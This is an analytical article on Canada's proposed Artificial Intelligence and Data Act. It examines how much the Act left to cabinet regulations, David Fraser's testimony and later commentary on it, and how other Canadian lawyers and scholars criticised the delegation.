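# David Fraser on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and what it left to regulation

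## What AIDA said and what it left to regulations

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a Canadian federal bill to regulate artificial intelligence in the private sector, but it never became law. François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced it in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022. The other parts of Bill C-27 would have replaced the federal privacy law for businesses and created a tribunal to hear appeals under the new law. AIDA's main duties fell on the people responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, but the bill left Cabinet to define that term later by regulation. David Fraser, a privacy lawyer in Halifax, was among the Canadian lawyers who commented on the bill.

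The House approved Bill C-27 at second reading on 24 April 2023, in two recorded votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and sent it to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. The committee held 34 meetings on it between 26 September 2023 and 26 September 2024, and was still studying it when the bill lapsed at prorogation, the formal end of a parliamentary session. The session ended on 6 January 2025, according to the official record, the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022).

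### How an act leaves matters to regulations

Regulations are laws made under authority that an act of Parliament gives to someone else, usually cabinet or a minister, and they must stay within the limits of that authority. For example, the Patent Act requires a fee for filing an application, and regulations set the amount. Cabinet can then change the amount without Parliament passing a new bill. Lawyers call an act framework legislation when it goes much further, creating powers and general duties but leaving much of the substance to regulations.

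A framework law is not irregular in itself. The Privy Council Office's *Guide to Making Federal Acts and Regulations*, the federal government's manual for officials, acknowledges that most legislative schemes depend on regulations to work. Under the guide, "matters of fundamental importance" belong in the bill so that parliamentarians can debate them, and drafters must not word regulation-making powers more widely than necessary. Cabinet must specifically authorize any power that involves important matters of policy, or that sets penalties for serious offences, before anyone drafts it. Where regulations are an important part of a new scheme, the guide suggests starting on a draft or summary of them alongside the bill.

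A joint committee of both houses of Parliament scrutinises regulations after they are made and can recommend that the House revoke one. But the House of Commons' *Chapter 17 Delegated Legislation* explains that this scrutiny is meant to ensure that regulations do not exceed the powers Parliament granted. The check therefore catches less when Parliament grants broad powers.

AIDA split the power to make regulations between cabinet and the minister, though both sets are commonly called "ISED regulations", after the department responsible (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada). Section 36 gave the larger share to the Governor in Council, which is cabinet acting formally. Cabinet would have set the criteria for high-impact systems and the rules on assessing and mitigating risk. Section 37 gave the minister narrower powers over records, public descriptions and the form of notices.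 ISED would probably have drafted both sets, since a regulation usually begins as a proposal from the department in charge of the act, but cabinet would still have had legal authority over the most important questions. The minister could delegate nearly every other power to a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, an official of the same department, but not the power to make regulations.

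### The 2022 text, section by section

The table sets out the provisions as introduced. The wording comes from *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), which compares the 2022 and 2023 texts.

| Section | What the text fixed | What it left open | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, high-impact system | The term | The criteria | Cabinet |
| 6, anonymized data | A duty to have measures on anonymizing, using and managing data | The content of the measures | Cabinet |
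| 7, assessment | A duty to assess whether a system is high-impact | The method | Cabinet |
| 8, mitigation | A duty to identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm or biased output | The content of the measures | Cabinet |
| 9, monitoring | A duty to monitor compliance with the mitigation measures and their effectiveness | The content of the monitoring | Cabinet |
| 10, records | A duty to record, in general terms, the measures and the reasons for the assessment | Details and any further records | Minister |
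| 11, publication | A plain-language description on a public website, with listed contents | Timing, manner and extra contents | Minister |
| 12, notice | A duty to notify the minister of material harm as soon as feasible | The meaning of "material"; the rules for the notice | Cabinet for the first, minister for the second |
| 29, administrative penalties | Their purpose: compliance, not punishment | Which breaches count, amounts, defences, appeals | Cabinet |
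| 30, fines | The offence, the maximum fines, a due-diligence defence | Nothing of its own | Nobody |

Section 5 defined a high-impact system as one that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations", and the 2022 text gave cabinet no list to start from and no factors to weigh. Until cabinet made those regulations, no system could meet the definition, so sections 8, 9, 11 and 12 would have applied to nobody. Amendments that the minister proposed in November 2023 would have put a list in a schedule.

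The bill did define some other terms, but broadly. It defined an AI system as any technological system that processes data about human activities, at least partly autonomously, through machine learning "or another technique" to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. BLG's *Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2022), a bulletin from a Canadian law firm, warned that "another technique" could cover a lot of software that few people would call AI. "Harm" covered physical or psychological injury, property damage and economic loss, but only when suffered by individuals, not organisations. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) pointed out that the definition didn't require harm to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

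AIDA only partly defined "biased output." The term meant output that adversely differentiates between people "without justification" on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as sex or disability. Those grounds are well known, but section 36 left cabinet to decide what would count as a justification, which is often the whole dispute in a discrimination case.

Section 6, on anonymized data, applied to all AI systems, not only high-impact ones. AIDA did not define "anonymized". BLG thought it reasonable to use the definition in the companion privacy bill, which required an irreversible and permanent change to the data so that nobody could identify an individual from it by any means. That definition fit AIDA awkwardly, because the privacy bill did not apply to data that met the standard, while AIDA still imposed duties relating to it.

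Sections 7 to 9 imposed duties to be carried out "in accordance with the regulations", but left unclear who had to do what. They applied to any "person responsible" for a system, which meant anyone who designed it, developed it, made it available or managed its operation in the course of international or interprovincial trade. As written, they therefore gave the developer of a system and the customer running it the same duties. BLG expected that the two might need quite different assessments and safeguards, and looked to the regulations to specify them.

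AIDA spelled out the publication duty in section 11 more fully than its other duties. Whoever made a high-impact system available had to describe its intended use, its intended outputs and the mitigation measures, and whoever managed its operation had to describe its actual use, its actual outputs and the same measures. Regulations could add to these requirements, but a company could have written most of the description from the bill alone. Sookman's remark that "all of the obligations" awaited future regulations is therefore too strong on this point. He is right about scope, since nobody could tell from the bill which systems needed a description.

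In *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, the Library of Parliament's guide for parliamentarians, Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022) noted that "material harm" in section 12 was undefined and that regulations would define it.

AIDA set out enforcement in more detail. The minister could order a company to hand over its records, or to pay for an audit if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe it had broken sections 6 to 12. If a high-impact system gave rise to a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using or supplying it. Section 29 only outlined the administrative penalties, leaving cabinet to decide which breaches would carry a penalty, how to grade those breaches from minor to very serious, how much to charge and who would impose the penalties.

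### What did not wait for regulations

The bill set maximum fines from the start. Under section 30, an organisation that contravened any of sections 6 to 12, or obstructed or misled the minister or an auditor, faced a fine of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of its gross global revenues, whichever was greater, on indictment (the more serious procedure), and up to C$5 million or 2 per cent on summary conviction. For an individual, the fine was at the court's discretion on indictment and at most C$50,000 on summary conviction. Parliament would therefore have set the fines before cabinet had defined most of the breaches. In practice, nobody could have been fined for mishandling a high-impact system until the criteria for such systems existed.

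Part 2 of AIDA, by contrast, created criminal offences that covered any AI system and needed no regulations to define them. Section 38 made it an offence to possess or use personal information to build or run an AI system while knowing or believing that the information came from a crime. A foreign act counted if it would have been an offence in Canada. Section 39 made it an offence to make a system available without lawful excuse, knowing that it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, or being reckless about that, if the harm or damage then occurred. It was also an offence to release a system with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss to an individual, if its use caused that loss.

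Under section 40, an organisation faced a fine of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of gross global revenues on indictment, and up to C$20 million or 4 per cent on summary conviction, whichever was greater in each case. An individual could go to prison for up to five years less a day on indictment, or two years less a day on summary conviction, where the fine was capped at C$100,000. Charland and colleagues found no definition of "serious" harm, so courts would have had to work out what it meant. Courts ordinarily do this with criminal statutes, and they could have started without waiting for cabinet to act. Cabinet still had to decide only the start date, because under section 41 every provision of AIDA came into force on a day that cabinet would choose.

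### A Halifax company reads the bill

Suppose a company in Halifax trains software on past job applications to rank new applicants, and sells it to employers across Canada. In the summer of 2022, its managers read the text of AIDA to learn their duties.

They can quickly establish that Part 1 covers them. Software that learns from old applications and recommends candidates is an AI system, and selling it across provincial borders is interprovincial trade. If they had sold only to employers in Nova Scotia, they could have argued that Part 1 didn't apply, although BLG doubted that many systems would stay within one province. The company is a "person responsible" because it designed the software and sells it, and each employer that runs the software probably is too. De Sousa and Dyck (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Canada*, expected this overlap to change software licences,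 with sellers seeking rights to audit their customers.

Next, section 7 requires them to assess whether the software is high-impact. Most of their other duties depend on the answer, but in 2022 the criteria do not exist, so they can only guess. A tool that affects people's chances of work looks like an obvious candidate, and BLG suggested that the criteria would probably refer to the potential for harm or biased output. They would have had more support for guessing that the tool is high-impact by the end of 2023, when recruitment and hiring appeared in the first item of the minister's proposed schedule.

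Whether or not they decide that the software is high-impact, they must record the reasons for their assessment, and they need measures under section 6 if they anonymized the old applications before training on them. They do not know what those measures must include, or whether deleting names and addresses counts as anonymizing. Under the privacy bill's definition it very likely would not, because a work history alone can identify a person.

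If they treat the software as high-impact to be safe, section 8 requires them to look for biased output, so they know to check whether it ranks women below equally qualified men. They do not know which test to run, how often to repeat it, how large a gap is tolerable or what justifies a difference. For example, software that favours applicants with a driving licence will rank some people with disabilities lower. That may be justified for a courier's job but not for a desk job, and the rules on justification are among those that cabinet has yet to write. Section 9 then requires them to monitor their safeguards, even though they had to decide for themselves what those safeguards should be.

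The public description is easier, and the managers can draft it that afternoon, leaving out only the publication date and whatever the minister may add. Section 12 is harder. If a faulty update drops two hundred qualified applicants to the bottom of the list for a week, some of them have probably lost income, which is economic loss. But the managers cannot say whether that loss is "material", and so whether the company must notify the minister.

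A company can calculate its maximum fine on indictment for one offence under section 30, which is the greater of C$10 million and 3 per cent of revenue. The percentage exceeds C$10 million only when revenue is above about C$333 million, so the maximum for a smaller company is C$10 million. For a company with annual revenue of C$20 million, that is half a year's revenue. Due diligence would be a defence, but it is difficult to prove diligence in following rules that nobody has published. BLG did report that ISED officials had told a briefing to expect a significant transition period between the bill's adoption and its coming into force.

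The criminal offences are the Act's clearest rules for the managers. They would have been barred from training on applications they knew or believed to be stolen. Section 39 would rarely have applied to them, because a bad ranking seldom causes serious physical or psychological harm, and economic loss counts there only with intent to defraud. A ranking tool that carelessly kept people from getting jobs would have fallen under sections 7 to 12 if cabinet had classified it as high-impact.

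## What Fraser said about AIDA

David Fraser is an internet and privacy lawyer and a partner at the law firm McInnes Cooper in Halifax. He writes the Canadian Privacy Law Blog and makes videos to go with its posts. According to *About David*, the firm's biography of him, he regularly advises Google and formerly chaired the national privacy and access law section of the Canadian Bar Association.

Fraser wrote about Bill C-27 within days of its introduction, but at first only about privacy. In an overview posted on 20 June 2022, he listed AIDA as the third of the bill's three new laws and said he would have to leave it "to another episode". A week later, in *Preparing for Canada's new Consumer Privacy Protection Act* (2022), he told businesses how to get ready for the new privacy law, including by reviewing their retention schedules and supplier contracts. He gave no equivalent advice about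 AIDA, though he thought Parliament might well pass the bill by the end of the year, largely unchanged.

### Before the industry committee, October 2023

Fraser testified at the industry committee's 91st meeting, on 24 October 2023. He appeared in a personal capacity, though he said his work with clients informed his opinions. In a letter of 3 October, the minister had outlined his planned amendments to AIDA for the committee, including proposed classes of high-impact systems, but the full wording came five weeks after Fraser testified.

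Fraser spent most of his five-minute opening statement on the privacy part of the bill (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2023). He told the MPs that the existing federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), "works pretty well as it is". If they wanted large penalties anyway, he wanted a court or an independent tribunal to impose them, because he thought the Privacy Commissioner should not be both investigator and judge.

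Fraser discussed AIDA briefly at the end of his remarks. He said it should have been a separate bill with a separate study. He called excluding the government from it "dangerous", since the government has guns and decides who gets benefits and who may immigrate. He thought the bill was open to a constitutional challenge, and he doubted that it matched the rules of Canada's trading partners. He wanted reciprocal recognition, so that a company complying with European rules that Canada had accepted as substantially similar would not have to start again. He also wanted research and development taken out of the bill, because in his view AI poses no real risk to anyone until it reaches the public. He said he had "a longer list" but had run out of time.

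Others in the room did raise how much AIDA left to regulation. Daniel Therrien, a former Privacy Commissioner, spoke a few minutes after Fraser and called the act "brief, even skeletal". He found the approach defensible because AI was changing quickly, as long as the act itself recognised fundamental rights such as privacy. Rick Perkins, a Conservative MP from Nova Scotia, called AIDA a "blank slate" and told Fraser that it set out no public policy framework and amounted to "Trust us; we'll do it all in regulation".

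Perkins instead asked Fraser why the bill might be open to a "charter challenge", which is a claim that a law violates the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Charter protects people's rights against governments. Fraser had spoken of a constitutional challenge, which is broader, and his answer concerned the division of powers, the constitutional split of law-making authority between Parliament and the provinces. Broadly, Parliament regulates trade that crosses borders, and the provinces regulate most business within their borders.

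Fraser said that Parliament has very little jurisdiction over, for example, a computer science researcher at the University of Toronto. He said it also cannot, in the vast majority of situations, regulate a small company in Nova Scotia or British Columbia that decides to use an AI system. He accepted that some uses of AI would fall under federal jurisdiction, but predicted "significant gaps" where others did not.

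The small-company example supports the claim that AIDA would have reached few businesses better than it supports the claim that a court would have struck the act down. Since Part 1 covered only international and interprovincial trade, a court could have held that a purely local company fell outside it and left the act standing. The more serious danger for the government was that a court might see the reference to trade as a pretext and conclude that AIDA regulated how businesses in general build and use software. The criminal offences in Part 2 would probably have been safer, since Parliament has a separate power over criminal law.

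Neither version of Fraser's argument depends on who fills in the details. He could have made the same objection if Parliament had written a complete definition of high-impact systems into the act. Perkins's time ran out after Fraser's answer, and Fraser never said whether he agreed with Perkins's "Trust us" description.

Fraser came somewhat closer to the subject in two later answers. Francesco Sorbara, a Liberal MP, asked whether the legislation was robust enough to cope with changing technology. Fraser said he expected it to prove "resilient" and saw no pitfalls that would necessarily bring Parliament back to it in five or ten years. Sorbara had mentioned both privacy and AI, but the discussion had been about the privacy act, so Fraser was probably describing that act rather than praising AIDA's flexibility.

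Fraser's other answer was about a privacy clause that let organisations disclose personal information without consent for statistics or research. He shared Perkins's concern about "something that's so open-ended" and pointed out that similar provisions in existing laws had more safeguards, such as a privacy impact assessment or approval by a research ethics board. So he was willing to criticise a bill for leaving safeguards out of its text. But his complaint was that the clause allowed companies too much, and he did not discuss what cabinet might add by regulation.

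### Five lessons from the failed bill, March 2025

Prorogation ended Bill C-27 in January 2025. On 3 March, McInnes Cooper (2025) published *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*, by Fraser and Sarah Anderson Dykema. They thought a future government would inevitably try to regulate AI again, and offered it five lessons. They also noted that many people had been surprised to find AIDA in a privacy bill, and that many had objected to the lack of consultation beforehand.

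The government had promoted AIDA as a way to align Canada with its trading partners, but Fraser and Dykema began by saying that it had failed to do so. Two laws can use similar words for high-risk systems and still be incompatible if their definitions and duties differ. Fraser and Dykema's main example was the treatment of generative, general-purpose AI as automatically high-risk, which they called "radically out of step" with other countries. That example must come from the 2023 amendments, because the 2022 text did not classify any kind of system as high-impact.

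Their remedy was a law compatible with the European Union's AI Act and, ideally, mutual recognition of compliance. A Halifax company that had assessed its hiring software for European customers could then use the same assessment in Canada. Canada could have allowed this on its own, but Canadian companies would have needed the EU's agreement to get the same treatment in Europe. Fraser had told the committee that he mostly advises international businesses, which usually want to make privacy programmes designed for places like Europe and California work in Canada. Later in March he again discussed aligning Canadian rules with global standards, in *Privacy, Technology, and the Law* (2025), an episode of the podcast All Hands on Tech.

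In the article, Fraser and Dykema explained their objection to excluding government, which Fraser had not had time to do in 2023. A customer who dislikes how a bank uses AI can switch banks, but nobody can choose a different tax authority or immigration department. The state also makes some life-or-death decisions, so Fraser and Dykema thought its AI use was riskier than that of a bank or grocery store. They pointed out that privacy and human rights laws already bind both businesses and governments, and wanted AI legislation to cover every organisation in both sectors.

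A federal act could not easily regulate AI across the whole public sector because of the constitutional division of powers, the subject of Fraser and Dykema's next lesson. Provinces run most hospitals, schools and welfare programmes, so such an act would run into that division even sooner than AIDA did. Fraser and Dykema described AIDA as "arguably exposed" to a constitutional challenge. As a warning, they cited the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Reference re Impact Assessment Act*, which held that much of a federal environmental assessment law exceeded Parliament's powers. The case did not concern software, so it supports them only by analogy, but it showed that the court was willing to enforce the limits against a major federal statute.

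The article also addressed the reply that AIDA's stated purpose was to regulate international and interprovincial trade in AI systems. Fraser and Dykema wrote that putting those words in the act "doesn't make it so". They suggested that Ottawa and the provinces design a joint scheme through a body such as the Uniform Law Conference of Canada, which drafts model laws for governments to adopt. This would have eased the conflict between their two lessons, since each province could have covered its own public sector. But it would have been slow, and any province could have declined to take part.

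Their fourth lesson was a criticism of AIDA that Fraser had not made before the committee. The AI and Data Commissioner would have been a civil servant reporting to the industry minister, which they said would undermine the office's independence, credibility and authority. They wanted an independent officer of Parliament instead, and named the Privacy Commissioner, the Competition Commissioner, the Human Rights Commissioner and the Auditor General as models. The Competition Commissioner is a poor example. That commissioner is not an officer of Parliament and heads a bureau within ISED, the department that would have housed the AI commissioner. The Privacy Commissioner and the Auditor General are better examples. Their concern about independence is reasonable, because the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would also have supervised the person policing it.

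The article ended with research and development. Fraser and Dykema argued that AI reasonably presents a risk of harm only when somebody deploys and uses it, so the duty to assess, document and mitigate risk should apply at that stage. They said any future law should regulate research lightly, if at all, and that AIDA, as drafted, covered even the most basic research. That may overstate AIDA's reach, since a professor who never put a system on the market could have argued that the work was not done in the course of trade.

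A stronger objection to waiting for deployment is that hiring software may learn bias from old records during training, and the employer who later buys it may be unable to find or correct that bias. Fraser and Dykema could answer that an assessment just before release would catch it in time. But that assessment would require the developer to have kept good records during development, which is one of the burdens they wanted to lighten.

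### The privacy and online safety bills of June 2026

Fraser's complaints about how much a bill left to regulations were about bills that came after AIDA. Bill C-36, which the government introduced on 15 June 2026, would replace the privacy portions of PIPEDA with a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act and move enforcement from the Privacy Commissioner to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. Unlike Bill C-27, it includes no separate AI act.

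Fraser approved of that omission. In *Canada's proposed new privacy law*, a post of 29 June 2026, he wrote that the AI legislation should never have been part of Bill C-27. He had already asked the committee for a separate bill in 2023.

Near the end of the post, Fraser noted with some surprise that nothing in Bill C-36 expressly allowed companies to collect public personal information from the internet to train AI models. He then added that "like so many recent bills, a huge amount is left to the regulations". He had given an example earlier in the post. Companies would have to carry out a privacy impact assessment before sending personal information abroad, but future regulations would determine exactly what the assessment must contain. AIDA had similarly required systems to be assessed but left the method to regulations.

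Fraser made the complaint more strongly about Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would regulate social media and AI chatbots. In a summary posted on 17 June, he wrote that "a massive amount of the substance of its application" would depend on government regulations and on rules from the new commission. He was warning that nobody could yet tell how the act would work in practice. Critics had said much the same about AIDA.

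Fraser did not name Bill C-27 when he wrote "so many recent bills", though the phrase could include it and readers who remember AIDA will probably think of it. In the same post, he was much more worried about who would enforce the new privacy law. He expected the new privacy commissioner to be less independent than the current one and "more beholden to the government". He also wanted the law to separate the commission's investigators from the members who would hear disputes.

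### Whether he called AIDA an "empty shell"

Fraser did not call AIDA an empty shell, or make that argument in other words, in his testimony, the 2025 article or the June 2026 posts. He may have made the argument elsewhere, most likely in the episode on AIDA that he mentioned in June 2022, if he recorded it. He could hardly have explained the bill's main duties at that time without saying that cabinet had yet to define high-impact systems. But that is a guess about what he would have said, not a sound basis for attributing the phrase or the argument to him.

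Fraser's silence on delegation before the committee is weak evidence of his priorities, since he had five minutes for the whole of Bill C-27 and said that he had more objections. The 2025 article is better evidence. He and Dykema had no such time limit and could look back on the entire debate, yet they left delegation out of their five lessons. Four of the five expanded on points from his testimony, so his main objections had hardly changed in seventeen months. They may have omitted delegation because the minister's amendments had by then proposed a list of high-impact systems, which made the gap in the 2022 text look less important, but the article does not discuss this.

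Fraser's liking for PIPEDA also doesn't show that he was comfortable with AIDA's design. PIPEDA is a general law too, and he praised it for being technologically neutral. But Parliament attached PIPEDA's ten principles to the act in a schedule, so a business could read them from the start and work out roughly what to do. AIDA's text gave businesses much less guidance. Given his remarks about the 2026 bills, Fraser might well have agreed with Perkins if the MP had asked him directly about regulations. But he ranked the objection to leaving details to regulation below his concerns about the constitution, the exclusion of government, trade, research and the commissioner's independence, all of which would have remained even if Parliament had written every detail into the act.

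## How other Canadian lawyers and scholars criticised the delegation

Several other Canadian lawyers and scholars made delegation a main complaint about AIDA. They argued that cabinet and the minister would make decisions that belonged to Parliament, that businesses could not plan for duties that had not yet been written, and that the public could not tell what the act would protect it from. All three problems came from the same gaps in the text, but a single remedy might not fix them all. If Parliament had to approve each regulation, for example, MPs would regain some control, but a company reading the bill in 2022 would still not know its duties.

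### Decisions that belonged to Parliament

Barry Sookman, senior counsel at the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, made the fullest case against the delegation. In a January 2023 post, later updated, he compared AIDA to a box of shape-changing puzzle pieces with no picture on the lid. Because the bill defined AI systems and harm so broadly, he thought it could reach basic cruise control, or a robot vacuum cleaner that might knock over a flower pot. The bill gave cabinet hardly any guidance on where to set limits, though nobody expected it to regulate harms that minor.

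Sookman was more worried about politically contentious choices. Cabinet could have classed the algorithms that spread disinformation or hate speech as high-impact, and so decided how to weigh online safety against free expression. It might also have used AIDA to settle disputes over training AI on artists' work. He doubted that "non-democratically elected officials" should make such decisions. That phrase is unfair to cabinet, whose members are nearly all elected MPs. His argument about procedure was better. A bill goes through debate and committee hearings, whereas he expected the public to get perhaps 60 days to comment on draft regulations.

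Sookman did not claim that the delegation was necessarily unconstitutional, since the Supreme Court of Canada has let Parliament delegate broadly. He relied on Justice Suzanne Côté's warning against unfettered discretion, in her dissent in the 2021 carbon-pricing case, and on the American rule that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Neither the dissent nor the American rule binds Canadian courts, so his argument was better suited to persuading MPs than judges. He treated the division of powers, the basis of Fraser's constitutional objection, as a separate concern.

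Sookman's strongest comparisons were with laws that delegate power but, unlike AIDA, give guidance that limits its use. The Canada Consumer Product Safety Act gives the government very broad powers, and he noted that more than 35 regulations were in force under it. But it defines a "danger to health or safety", so a reader can judge whether a regulation serves the act's purpose. The draft EU AI Act listed criteria for adding systems to its high-risk category, such as how severe the harm could be and whether people could opt out.

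He was sharper when he testified to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 28 November 2023. He said AIDA had no definition of a high-impact system, no criteria and no guiding principles, and called it "an affront to parliamentary sovereignty". He asked whether quantum computing or the climate crisis would be handled the same way next. The minister's October letter had not changed his mind. He had not yet seen the full amendments, which the minister sent to the committee that day. "Affront" is an overstatement, because Parliament could have amended or repealed AIDA at any time, but MPs would have voted on the bill without knowing which businesses it would regulate or how.

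The Canadian Civil Liberties Association reached a similar view out of concern for human rights. In its *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology regarding Bill C-27*, Konikoff, Alford-Duguid and Mendelsohn Aviv (2023) wrote that cabinet could change regulations far more easily than Parliament could change an act. A later government could therefore weaken the protections without a vote in the House. The minister's office had praised the bill's flexibility, but they thought the office was confusing agility with a lack of rules.

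The preamble to Bill C-27 called for an "agile regulatory framework", a term from software development, where teams work flexibly and respond to change. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued in *Regulating AI in Canada* (2023) that agile regulation requires a regulator that experiments, measures the results and adapts. One method is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. AIDA set up no such process and simply moved the rule-making from Parliament to the executive.

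Her distinction is useful because Cabinet can correct a bad rule quickly only if somebody is collecting evidence that the rule is bad. But a regulator that has learned something also needs a quick way to change the rules, and regulations provide one.

Scassa also thought that cabinet might pass some of the work on to others by adopting technical standards in AIDA's regulations. She suggested it might do so for anonymizing data, auditors' qualifications and possibly risk assessment. She doubted that civil society or the wider public were represented in negotiating those standards. Industry could therefore have had a large say in duties whose content Parliament had never debated.

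### Duties that businesses could not plan for

Sookman expected the uncertainty to discourage investment, because companies choosing where to develop AI would see unknown duties as a reason to avoid Canada. He told the committee that nobody knew what the regulations would require, although everyone knew how large the fines could be. AIDA's maximum fines were C$10 million or more, compared with C$5 million for most offences under the Consumer Product Safety Act.

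He had little direct evidence that vagueness itself would drive investment away. In his post he cited a survey in which half the European start-ups questioned feared that the EU AI Act would slow innovation, but the draft EU act was much more detailed than AIDA. If anything, the survey suggests that many start-ups would have disliked AIDA even if it had spelled out every duty.

Besides finding AIDA's duties too vague, Sookman thought the bill was too rigid about who owed them. It gave the same duties to everyone responsible for a system, from its designers to its operators. But a cloud company that rents out AI tools cannot see everything its customers do with them, and volunteers who write open-source software have no compliance department. Regulations might not have solved this problem. BLG had looked to them to tell such groups apart, but Sookman was less confident because AIDA's own definitions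 did not.

Scassa warned that parts of AIDA might never take effect. Her example was Canada's 2010 anti-spam law, which included a right for individuals to sue that they still could not use twelve years later. She blamed missing regulations, which is not quite accurate, because cabinet had set a start date of July 2017 for that right and then suspended it shortly beforehand. The example still supports her concern, because AIDA also left its start date to cabinet.

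Maroussia Lévesque and Florian Martin-Bariteau (2023) wrote about legal certainty in *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government*, an article for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They argued that the undefined powers should alarm businesses as well as the public, and that the bill was an incomplete legal framework because its undefined terms only hinted at obligations.

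Sookman told the committee that the government expected to spend two years on the regulations. He suggested that Parliament instead use those two years to study the subject and pass a proper bill, and said that no time would be lost. This assumes that the new bill would need few regulations of its own, since drafting them would start only after it passed.

### Protection that the public could not assess

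Without a definition of "high-impact", the public could not know which systems would be subject to safeguards. Konikoff and colleagues asked whether the term would mean the systems that did the most harm, affected the most people or were used by the most businesses. An applicant whom the Halifax company's software ranked last would not have been able to tell from the 2022 text whether the company had any duty to look for bias against her.

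Konikoff and colleagues also objected to letting cabinet decide when biased output was justified. They wanted to delete both that power and the words "without justification", because they thought no bias against a disadvantaged group could be acceptable. Their proposal goes too far, because without those words even a courier firm's preference for licensed drivers could count as biased output. Canadian human rights law already allows genuine job requirements, and Parliament could have written that test into AIDA.

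Cabinet could also have narrowed the act's scope. Scassa pointed out that Cabinet could exempt products and services controlled by additional federal or provincial departments and agencies, and she expected the list of exclusions to grow. Fraser objected to excluding government but did not mention that regulations could extend the exclusion.

Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau were just as concerned about who would enforce the rules. They wrote that the minister would write the rules and then act as "judge, jury and executioner". This is partly wrong, because cabinet would have made the most important regulations and the courts would have tried the offences. It better describes the minister's power to make orders, such as an order to stop using a dangerous system. Scassa, who called the bill "almost a regulatory blank cheque", likewise objected that the minister responsible for supporting the AI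 industry would also regulate it.

Fraser and Dykema made a similar criticism when they asked for a commissioner independent of the minister. But this would have solved only part of the problem these scholars described, since cabinet could still have decided what the commissioner enforced.

### What the critics wanted instead

Three days before he testified, Sookman (2023) recommended a British private member's bill as a possible model for improving AIDA in *UK AI Regulation Bill*. Lord Holmes of Richmond had just introduced the bill in the House of Lords. It let a minister make regulations, but both Houses of Parliament had to approve the most important ones, and either House could annul the rest. It also set out principles for regulating AI, including safety, transparency, fairness and redress, and required any burden on business to be proportionate to its benefits. Sookman told the committee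 that parliamentary approval was "a brilliant approach", though he did not endorse the whole bill in his post.

The British bill left more to regulations than his praise suggests. Regulations would have created the new AI authority, and later ones could have changed its functions and even the principles. A vote in both Houses is a real check, but British legislators can usually only accept or reject a regulation, not amend it. Such a vote also would not have let businesses know in advance what the rules would be.

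The bill passed the Lords but lapsed when the government called the 2024 election, as Holmes explained in *Proposed AI Bill scuppered by general election*. It returned to the Lords on 4 March 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26*.

Sookman did not oppose regulations as such. In his January post, he asked for AIDA to include key definitions and enough guidance to show what the regulations were meant to achieve. He also wanted the justice minister and the Canadian Human Rights Commission to handle discrimination. At the hearing, he suggested letting several ministers make regulations in their own fields, with the labour minister covering employment, for example. That would have spread the delegated power among people who knew each subject.

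Konikoff and colleagues wanted Parliament to define high-impact systems in the act and add other categories modelled on the EU's, from unacceptable to limited-impact. Because definitions in an act can become outdated, they also proposed annual reports and periodic parliamentary reviews. At Sookman's hearing, the law professor Kristen Thomasen agreed that the act did not define "high-impact", but she preferred to drop the high-impact threshold and let regulations develop for different systems.

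Scassa wanted the government to scrap AIDA and consult properly. She contrasted AIDA with PIPEDA, the privacy law that Fraser had defended before the committee. PIPEDA's core principles came from a code that many interested groups had helped to write. She also suggested giving existing regulators more money and powers, and having an independent agency oversee any scheme like AIDA's. Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau also called for independent regulators with enough money and expert staff.

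Scott Lamb, a privacy lawyer at Clark Wilson in Vancouver, is the most direct comparison with Fraser. Like Fraser, he spent most of his opening statement to the committee on privacy, turned to AIDA at the end and wanted to protect research. But in the statement, which is on openparliament.ca, he said that the concept of a high-impact system "cannot be left" to regulations. He thought the concept was sound, and asked for extensive consultation, parliamentary review and a government analysis of such systems' impact, risks, transparency and safeguards. Lamb made his objection to delegation in two sentences, which slightly weakens the explanation that Fraser omitted the issue only because he was short of time.

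### The Canadian Bar Association and the comparison with Fraser

The criticism most like Fraser's came from the Canadian Bar Association's Privacy and Access Law Section, which he once chaired. The section's 2022 submission on Bill C-27 focused on the privacy and tribunal parts, according to National Magazine's *Making AI legislation work for Canadians*. It later addressed AIDA in a letter of 21 February 2024, *Bill C-27, Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022 (AIDA)*.

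In its letter, the section shared four of Fraser's concerns. It objected to excluding government and gave the example of visa decisions, where officials use AI and a rejected applicant needs a court's permission even to have the decision reviewed. It wanted to exempt research that posed no real risk of harm and was not yet in public use. It also asked for recognition of similar foreign rules and for a commissioner independent of the minister.

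The section complained that the bill lacked specifics about the minister's powers, but it did not object to leaving "high-impact system" undefined. AIDA allowed the minister to set up an advisory committee but did not specify who would sit on it or how it would work. The section wanted those details in the act or, failing that, a new power to set them by regulation. This shows that the section accepted regulations as a second-best solution, but not that it approved of AIDA's whole design, because the committee's details matter much less than the definition of a high-impact system.

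| Critic | How central delegation was | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser | Not among his stated objections to AIDA | A separate law that covers government, fits foreign rules, regulates research lightly and has an independent commissioner |
| Sookman | Central | Definitions and principles in the act, with Parliament approving major regulations; by November 2023, a new bill |
| Scassa | Central, along with the lack of an independent regulator | Scrap AIDA and consult |
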